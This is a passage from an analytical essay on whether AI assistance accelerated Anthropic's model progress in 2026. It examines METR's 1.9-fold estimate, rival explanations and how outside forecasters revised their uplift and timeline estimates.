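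METR also considered whether Anthropic's early progress was unusually slow. If a normal pace for the company would have been 20 points a year, its current pace is only 1.45 times normal. This is close to the 1.4 that METR got by including other companies' models.

### Comparison with the rest of the industry

Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the record score on Epoch AI's original index has risen linearly by 14 points a year, while models without reasoning have improved by 6 points a year. If Anthropic's index uses the same scale, its models improved at about the industry's pace until October 2025 and then at twice that pace.

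Epoch's straight line is compatible with METR's estimate, because a company that is behind can speed up without setting a new record. For example, if Anthropic was 7 points behind the leader in October 2025 and gained 15 points a year on it, catching up would take nearly six months. The record also leaves out unreleased models. But once Anthropic is ahead, the record should rise as fast as Anthropic's own scores. Epoch's uncertainty for a single model is fairly small. OpenAI's o3 scores 147, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, which is less than three months' progress. A sustained pace of 29 points a year should therefore be obvious in public scores within a year of Anthropic taking the lead. If the record kept rising by only 14 points a year, that would be strong evidence against METR's estimate.

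The most serious rival explanation comes from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Shortly after METR's report, nostalgebraist separated Epoch's scores by company and found that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025, when their pace increased by about the same factor of 2. That change is visible in the ordinary index without any unreleased models.

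OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once. Nobody attributes OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents, because agents were not good enough in 2024. The usual explanation is large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. nostalgebraist asks why the same method, adopted a year later, would not also explain Anthropic's acceleration. If it does, Anthropic's new pace could last for some time without much help from AI, as OpenAI's apparently did.

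OpenAI's recent record gives this argument some support. Its researchers also rely heavily on coding agents, so if agents had caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI should have sped up again. Its published figures suggest a rise of only 1.2 to 1.4 times since August 2025, well below 1.9. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI paused some of its training over security problems and its agents may help less than Anthropic's.

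Industry-wide trends can also mislead in the other direction. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. OpenAI was growing at 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic at about 10 times, and much of the apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's increasing share of the total. The record on Epoch's index could likewise start to rise faster just because the lead passes from a slower company to a faster one.

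### How much of the acceleration did AI cause?

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this guess substantially uncertain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) points out that METR cited no decisive evidence for it.

The clearest step is ruling out training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Anthropic was already using more compute for each new model before October 2025, so the old pace of 15 points a year already includes that growth. To explain the acceleration, compute would have had to grow much faster than before. In the example from Anthropic's safety policy, a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, so progress at 1.9 times the normal pace would multiply it by 9^1.9, or about 65. If algorithms still contributed a factor of 3, training compute would have to grow about 22-fold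 in a year. METR had the company's compute figures and would almost certainly have noticed such a large increase.

METR says it would normally be surprised by a marked acceleration, because without faster growth in compute, such an acceleration probably requires a large increase in something else. But AI use at Anthropic had clearly increased a great deal, and the interviews and staff surveys were consistent with a large effect.

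This makes AI a plausible main cause, but other things at Anthropic were changing too. Ruling out faster growth in training compute does not rule out faster hiring, more compute for experiments, or a better training method. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, by dprkay's count, two mention hiring, and one of them calls it the biggest factor. Another researcher favors a cause other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

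A rough check is to ask how large researcher uplift would have to be. Under Greenblatt's assumptions about compute and about the role of algorithms,

overall pace = 1/3 + 2/3 × (researcher uplift)^0.55

The table compares the result with the rise from 1 to 1.9 that METR measured.

| Researcher uplift | Overall pace | Share of the rise that AI would explain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess for April) | 1.18 | 20% |
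| 2.5 (Kwa's estimate for coding agents) | 1.44 | about half |
| 3.8 | 1.72 | 80% |
| 6 (staff polls in mid-2026) | 2.12 | more than all of it |

Under these assumptions, METR's 80% is right only if staff work about 3.8 times as fast as they would with just the AI help they had in the baseline period. That is higher than either outside estimate but lower than what staff reported. Greenblatt and Kwa wrote before Anthropic had its latest internal models, so a figure near 3.8 for October is possible. But on the public evidence, a share closer to half seems as easy to defend as 80%.

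METR thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025, and the timing supports this. Kwa's formula gives a researcher uplift of 1.2 to 1.6 then, depending on how wordy AI's code was. That would have raised the overall pace to between 1.07 and 1.2, which is at most about a fifth of the rise. Models released at that time also came out of research from earlier months, when AI helped even less. Something else must have started the acceleration, such as the reasoning training that nostalgebraist has in mind. For METR's guess to be right, that cause must have faded during 2026 while AI's contribution grew enough to replace it. Scores alone cannot show whether this happened, because they would rise just as fast if the original cause had continued.

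### Progress on which tasks?

METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", which have clear instructions and answers that are easy to check. AECI consists of such tasks, and METR is less sure how far the acceleration extends to broader or vaguer work. Naam points out that a program must be able to mark benchmark tasks as right or wrong, so benchmarks tend to leave out the messy parts of real work. But METR also found evidence that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

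METR's own tests don't settle the question either. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published results for publicly available models on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They concluded that abilities useful for AI research were improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure.

### AI working alone, and limits on further acceleration

Anthropic told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and much less by working alone. ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that, in METR's view, AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. But METR did see some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. As long as AI mainly assists, the time people need to choose experiments and judge results limits the speedup. That limit would largely disappear if AI could do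 those steps reliably too.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress over the next 12 months, and saw no evidence of a significant one in algorithmic improvement, training compute, compute for experiments, or data. It concluded that even faster acceleration was a significant risk. However, its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final view. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders cannot see why METR's view changed.

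Even if nothing stops progress, scarce compute can make each further gain in speed harder to get. Under Greenblatt's rule, doubling researcher uplift again, from 3.8 to 7.6, would raise the overall pace from about 1.7 to 2.4 times the old level.

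## How did outside forecasters revise their estimates during 2026?

In spring 2026, Greenblatt and Todd both estimated that AI was making overall AI progress about 1.2 times as fast. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project used a figure of about 1.7. Three months earlier, its most optimistic author had given that figure less than a 4% chance. Other commentators interpreted evidence from the same months as a one-time jump, or as a sign that benchmarks overstate the models' abilities.

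### Greenblatt: a large change of forecast, a small change of estimate

Greenblatt began the year expecting AI progress to be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025, but by March he expected it to be faster. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026; SWE means software engineering), he also raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%.

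Greenblatt revised his estimate mainly because of how well AI did on large software projects whose results are easy to check. An AI agent can write a set of tests for such a project and keep changing the program until it passes them, so a single bad decision rarely ruins the work. Greenblatt had expected the 50% time horizon on these tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tests, but he now thought it was about 20 times as long.

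Little AI research is like this, though. Many experiments need a lot of compute to check, and researchers have to judge which ones to run and what the results mean. Greenblatt had AI agents attempt both kinds of work. On two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a hard AI research problem, they made only as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week, mostly because they were bad at finding good ideas and choosing between them. These were informal trials on a handful of tasks, but they help explain why his forecast changed much more than his estimate of the current speedup.

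| Date of the estimate | Research engineering | Everything researchers do | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 1.2 times | – | 1.05 times |
| January 2026 (given in April) | 1.4 times | – | – |
| Start of April 2026 | 1.6 times | – | 1.15 or 1.2 times |
| After the Mythos Preview announcement | 1.75 times | 1.55 times | 1.18 times, by his rule |
| By August 2026 | – | 1.7 times | 1.23 times, by his rule |

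The figures for January and the start of April come from *My picture of the present in AI*. Greenblatt attributed the rise from 1.4 to 1.6 to better models and tools, and to people learning to use them and moving to work where AI helps more. He thought people might estimate that their current work would take 3 to 20 times as long without AI. The 1.6 is his guess at the speedup they would accept in exchange for giving up AI.

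He reduced 1.6 to 1.15 or 1.2 by applying his usual discounts for other labour, compute and larger training runs, and by assuming that better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress. The same steps with the exponents he published in 2025 and later give 1.12 to 1.17, so his figure is at the high end of what his method produces.

The estimate of 1.6 applied to OpenAI and Anthropic. Greenblatt expected Anthropic to be gaining more than OpenAI, and Google DeepMind to be gaining much less than either because its models were worse at coding and at acting as agents. He noted that Google's speedup could be a good deal larger if its staff were mostly using Anthropic's models under a deal for computing power.

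After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the engineering speedup from AI at the company to 1.75x. In autumn 2025 he had forecast that figure for the end of 2026, so by his own reckoning engineering was more than half a year ahead of his forecast. The effect on overall progress was small, because each discount applied in converting engineering speedup into overall progress shrinks the gain.

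Mowshowitz writes that Greenblatt expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and contrasts this with METR's doubling. The range is slightly wider than the one Greenblatt gave in April, but it fits his later estimate of 1.7 for researchers. METR's doubling is partly due to causes other than AI, which reduces the contrast. Even so, under Greenblatt's rule, an overall speedup of 1.7 from AI alone would require a researcher uplift of about 3.7, more than twice his last known estimate. Either his estimate was too low, METR attributes too much to AI, or the rule gives too little weight to labour.

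Greenblatt foresaw that progress would be faster in 2026 than in 2025, but he expected much of the gain to come from a large increase in training compute, mostly for pre-training. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Greenblatt had also allowed for improvements to pre-training itself, which METR's finding does not rule out.

### Todd's list of things to watch

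Todd reached the same estimate of 1.2 in spring 2026, but he started from Greenblatt's 1.6, so the two figures are not independent. He also made a rough argument of his own. On METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14-hour tasks half the time but reached an 80% success rate only on 1-hour tasks, and real research is messier than a test. He thought researchers could therefore automate less than half their work, which would make them less than twice as productive unless they switched to projects that need huge amounts of basic engineering.

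He was trying to explain why Mythos Preview seemed to represent about six months of progress in two. He considered four explanations:

- The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after lagging behind.
- Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which it could not keep doing.
- The model had learned general skills that would make progress on long tasks keep accelerating.
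- AI had made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to progress three times as fast.

Todd favoured the first two explanations. He doubted the fourth because his uplift estimates for Opus 4.6, the model available before Mythos, were too small to explain such a leap. Staff build a new model with older tools, so any large gain they report from using it applies to work on its successors.

Todd was puzzled that Mythos was ahead of trend on Anthropic's index but roughly on trend on Epoch's, and guessed that Anthropic's index contained more coding tasks. A reader explained that both charts used the same scores from Anthropic, but one compared Mythos with Anthropic's earlier models, while the other converted the scores to compare it with the whole industry. METR later found a similar difference, with an acceleration of 1.9 times for Anthropic's models and 1.4 times when it included other companies'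 models.

Todd listed indicators to watch over the next three months, including whether the next one or two big models would also be above trend. The first result supported his view, because Claude Opus 4.7 was barely above Anthropic's old line. Later results did not, because Anthropic's unreleased models kept the scores climbing steeply. METR's finding on training compute also counts against his second explanation, at least as an account of the whole year. It is still possible that Anthropic had been lagging behind, and METR offers that as one way to read the 1.4.

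The first indicator on Todd's list was Mythos's score on METR's time-horizon tests. He expected a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, based on Anthropic's index, which is longer than any task in the tests. The longest horizon on METR's chart for April was about 17 hours, according to Globaia, a site that charts AI trends. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable, so this result neither confirmed nor refuted Todd's conversion of the index into a time horizon.

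Todd also watched the cost of renting AI chips, which had usually fallen by about 30% a year but had risen by 30% in four months. If AI labour becomes more valuable, companies should pay more for the chips that run it. He asked whether the rise was just a temporary effect of popular coding tools. Even a lasting rise would show that AI is valuable to customers in general, not that it speeds up research.

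His estimate of 1.2 was for spring and METR's figures are for October, so they could both be right. If so, AI's contribution to overall progress rose from 1.2 to 1.7 in about six months, and the gain above 1 grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months. That is fast, but some of the evidence the AI Futures Project used in August suggested a similar rate.

### How the AI Futures Project came to track uplift

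The AI Futures Project had lengthened its forecasts at the end of 2025, partly because it expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. But in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software.

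Until August the AI Futures Project predicted that date from METR's time horizons. The forecasters were unhappy with it because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. On 16 August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift. The project gave coding uplift the most weight.

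It defines coding uplift as the speedup that AI gives software engineers at leading AI companies. Engineers also design systems and attend meetings, so this is somewhat broader than the speed of writing code. The simplest version of the model assumes that the gain, which is uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. With Kokotajlo's median values of 2 for the uplift in August 2026 and 5 months for the doubling time, the formula is

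uplift = 1 + (2 − 1) × 2^(months since August 2026 / 5)

Subtracting 1 makes sense because an uplift of 1 means no help. Going from 1.1 to 1.2 doubles the help, although speed rises by only 9%. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift from an automated coder at 20, which the formula reaches after about 21 months, in May 2028.

Extending the formula back in time gives an uplift of 1.44 in February 2026 and 1.19 in August 2025. Greenblatt's estimates for engineering were 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.2 in the second half of 2025, and his figures for January and April imply a doubling time of about five months. This close match is limited support for the formula, because Kokotajlo had partly deferred to Greenblatt and Lifland, who both sensed that the gain was doubling more slowly than the surveys suggested.

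Each of the three authors chose his own values and tried not to look at the model's results while doing so, though Lifland saw the simple version's results before settling on his.

#### The evidence for an uplift of 2

Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, because METR's second trial had found speedups of 1.04 to 1.2 times and METR believed the true gains were larger. The highest figure he had was the answer of 4 from Anthropic's staff. Greenblatt had also given him a private estimate that AI made AI research labour as a whole 1.7 times as productive, and Kokotajlo assumed the figure for coding alone would be higher.

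The coding uplift of 2 seems low next to the researcher uplift of 1.7. If AI helped only with coding and coding was half the job, a researcher uplift of 1.7 would require a coding uplift of about 2.9 in the Cobb-Douglas version of Kwa's model. A coding uplift of 2 fits only if AI also made the other half of the job about 1.45 times as fast. It is also far below the uplift Kwa inferred from Anthropic's eightfold growth in code. In the same version of his model, a coding uplift of 2 would mean that only a quarter of that growth was real.

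The result depends heavily on the starting value. The formula would reach 20 in spring 2030 if the uplift in August was 1.04, but around September 2027 if it was 4, as Anthropic's staff said in April.

#### The evidence for doubling every five months

The doubling time comes mostly from Anthropic's staff surveys, where the reported uplift rose from 1.25 for Sonnet 4.5 to 4 for Mythos Preview in about seven months. The gain (uplift minus 1) therefore grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Because Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, the forecasters calculated as if it had arrived when the trend predicted a model that good, which lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to 5 months out of respect for his colleagues' judgement.

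He accepted that staff probably overstate their uplift, but argued that this would not affect the doubling time much unless the bias had grown. That is true if staff always report, say, twice their true gain, because the error cancels, but not if they overstate their speed by a constant factor. For example, dividing both answers by 1.2 turns 1.25 and 4 into 1.04 and 3.3, so the gain (the amount above 1) grew 56-fold instead of 12-fold. Dividing by 1.5, the factor from METR's first trial, puts the earlier figure below 1, which leaves no initial gain from which to calculate a doubling time.

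More seriously, the two surveys asked different people different questions. METR's survey of technical workers, which used the same wording for both dates, implies that the gain doubled about every seven months between March 2025 and March 2026. Those workers had weaker models than Anthropic's staff, so the gain may have doubled faster at Anthropic. But a doubling time of five months is well within the range of the evidence, while 3.5 months depends heavily on a comparison that the surveys cannot support.

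#### A correction for help already received

The August update also fixed an error that had been harmless when AI contributed almost nothing. The model had treated the current pace of progress as the pace people would achieve alone, then added AI's help on top. Once AI contributes noticeably, this counts its current help twice and makes future progress look too fast. The update described AI as now "starting to non-negligibly speed things up", which is more cautious than its figures might suggest.

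They also regraded *AI 2027* and found that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The grade for the speedup of AI research was again much lower than the others, partly because they had since lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start of the scenario.

### From METR's 2 to 1.7

METR published its report on 5 November. Rodriguez writes that it changed the minds of some experts who had thought recursive self-improvement was further off. Five days later, six authors at the AI Futures Project announced in the title of an update that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 after all. According to Globaia, they took METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled and that AI caused about 80% of the increase, and concluded that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

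If one treats the causes as factors that multiply together, AI's part of a doubling is

2^0.8 = 1.74

and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or 1.15. Multiplying 1.74 by 1.15 gives 2 again. Adding gives a slightly different answer. A doubling raises the pace by 1, and 80% of that is 0.8, so AI would take the pace from 1 to 1.8. One can also ask how fast Anthropic would be going without AI's help. On the additive reading the answer is 1.2 times the old pace, so AI multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or 1.67.

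The choice between these methods matters much less than the two numbers that go into them. The table uses multiplication throughout.

| Pace compared with 2024 to mid-2025 | If AI caused half of the rise | If AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (low end of METR's range) | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 times (with other companies' models) | 1.18 | 1.31 |
| 2 times (METR's overall judgement) | 1.41 | 1.74 |
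| 3 times (high end of METR's range) | 1.73 | 2.41 |

A reader who took METR's wide range seriously and doubted the 80% could defend any value from about 1.1 to 2.4. Globaia notes that the six authors called their analysis highly preliminary and expected to find some modelling errors.

They concluded that progress was about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario's multiplier of 1.9 at the end of 2026 covers only algorithmic progress, so it can't be compared directly with an overall speedup of 1.7. If algorithms account for two thirds of all progress, that speedup requires algorithmic progress to go about 2.05 times as fast. If the scenario's multiplier kept growing at its 2026 rate, it would reach 2.05 in about February 2027, three to four months after October. The lead would be longer if algorithms accounted for a smaller share of progress.

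#### How surprised should the forecasters have been?

Their August figures implied a much smaller speedup. Kokotajlo's values give a coding uplift of about 2.3 in October. If coding is half of a researcher's job, that means an overall speedup of about 1.2 under Greenblatt's rule. Starting instead from Greenblatt's 1.7 for research labour and doubling the gain every five months gives about 1.3. This helps explain why even the most bullish author put the chance of a pace as fast as METR's below 4%.

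Forecasters who gave something a 4% chance usually move their estimate only part of the way when an uncertain measurement suggests that it has happened. Suppose a forecaster's best guess for October was 1.25, with a 4% chance of more than 1.7, and the new figure of 1.74 is typically off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, combining the forecast with the new figure gives a best estimate of about 1.3.

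The six authors revised their estimates by much more than this. All of them now expect that in 2027 AI will match the best human researchers in judgement and be able to do all of their coding. There is a reasonable defence of so large a change. A result to which a model gave a very low probability is also evidence that the model was too confident, and the August model depended on an uplift of 2, which Kwa's work had already suggested was too low. METR's assessment also drew on internal data that no forecaster had seen. But the defence requires trusting METR's judgement about the cause, the part of its report with the least public evidence.

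Mowshowitz, who changed his own views only slightly, thinks that people who made major changes must have been making a mistake before. He points out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had reported a speedup of at least 1.5 times, and that people inside the companies had long been saying that AI was advancing quickly. The first point is a fair criticism of anyone whose estimate was still 1.2 in October. It applies less to the August forecasts, because at that time Anthropic had said publicly only that the factor was below 2.

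### A jump or a loop?

On the same day as the AI Futures update, Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman published *SCHEME, SURA and that METR report* on the site Scheme. According to Globaia, they argued that a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a loop in which each gain in speed helps produce the next. If the jump came from one bigger training run, they thought the real speedup might be only 1.2 to 1.5 times.

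Their range can be reproduced from figures in this debate. The forum user dprkay found a lasting acceleration of about 1.6 times after allowing for a jump at Mythos. Subtracting Mythos's lead instead leaves about 1.5 times. AI's own contribution is between 1.4 and 1.5 times if it caused 80% of the remaining acceleration, and between 1.2 and 1.3 times if it caused half. The low reading is therefore consistent with METR's measurements.

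This explanation is weakest where it relies on a bigger training run, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. A better training method could still have caused a jump, which would look the same on a graph of scores. METR's public evidence does not rule that out.

The word "jump" could mean two things. Anthropic's scores may have jumped once, and its pace may now be only 1.2 to 1.5 times the old one, or its pace may have doubled permanently. The table shows the projected scores on Anthropic's index for the next year in each case, based on the old pace of 15 points a year. The last row uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that a self-reinforcing loop would produce four to five years of progress in 2027.

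| What happened in 2026 | Points gained in the next year |
|---|---|
| One jump in scores, real speedup of 1.2 to 1.5 times | 18 to 22 |
| Pace doubled and stays there | 30 |
| Each gain in speed produces the next | 60 to 75 |

These predictions differ enough that a year of scores should distinguish between them. In August, the AI Futures Project put the best score on Epoch's public index at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the record to 174, according to Globaia. At the August rate, the record would have been about 165, so it was more than half a year ahead of the trend.

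That is some evidence against a single jump at Mythos, because there is now a second jump to explain. The evidence is not strong, because Epoch recalculates the whole index when it adds models, which can shift earlier scores by a few points, and one unusually good model is little evidence about the slope. It also doesn't show that AI caused the gain.

Todd seems to have moved towards the faster view. Mowshowitz quotes him extrapolating Anthropic's automation index, which suggested to him that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. The share of work that Claude leads was 1% in March 2026, 3% in April, 12% in May, 14% in June, 22% in July and 26% in August. A straight line through the March and August figures would pass 50% in January 2027 and reach 100% that November.

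Claude's ratings of its own work are better supported than one might expect. Globaia reports that they exactly matched staff ratings 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time, while two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. But the extrapolation assumes that the last tasks will be as easy to hand over as the first. This is doubtful because, in Epoch AI's own list of research tasks, AI already leads on writing code and launching training runs but barely assists with decisions about what to work on, what to release and how to divide up compute.

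### Naam's evidence from other companies

Naam did not move towards the faster view. In November he was still arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict the influential forecasts. He does not blame the forecasters, who had to build their models before such data existed, but he thinks they should now use it.

In April, Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic's best internal model would do better than a randomly chosen Anthropic engineer half the time on typical engineering tasks, weighted by value, that would take the engineer about 5 hours. OpenAI's published success rates imply that its agents' 50% horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, was about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. The March figure is about a sixth of Greenblatt's, which suggests that Greenblatt may have overestimated how much agents could do alone. The comparison is rough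 because the estimates cover different companies, and OpenAI counts tasks that agents finish without anyone stepping in, while Greenblatt compared the model's work with an engineer's.

He may not have also overestimated the speedup, since Anthropic's acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people. Naam's evidence therefore weakens the estimate of 1.7 for October less than it weakens the forecast of four to five years' progress in 2027, which requires AI to take over a growing share of the work.

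Another gap in his argument is that it uses little data from Anthropic, where the evidence for acceleration is strongest, because the company has not published success rates as detailed as OpenAI's. OpenAI, for its part, has not opened its internal data on pace to a review like METR's. The disagreement of November 2026 illustrates Toner and colleagues' earlier warning that outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" of information from companies.
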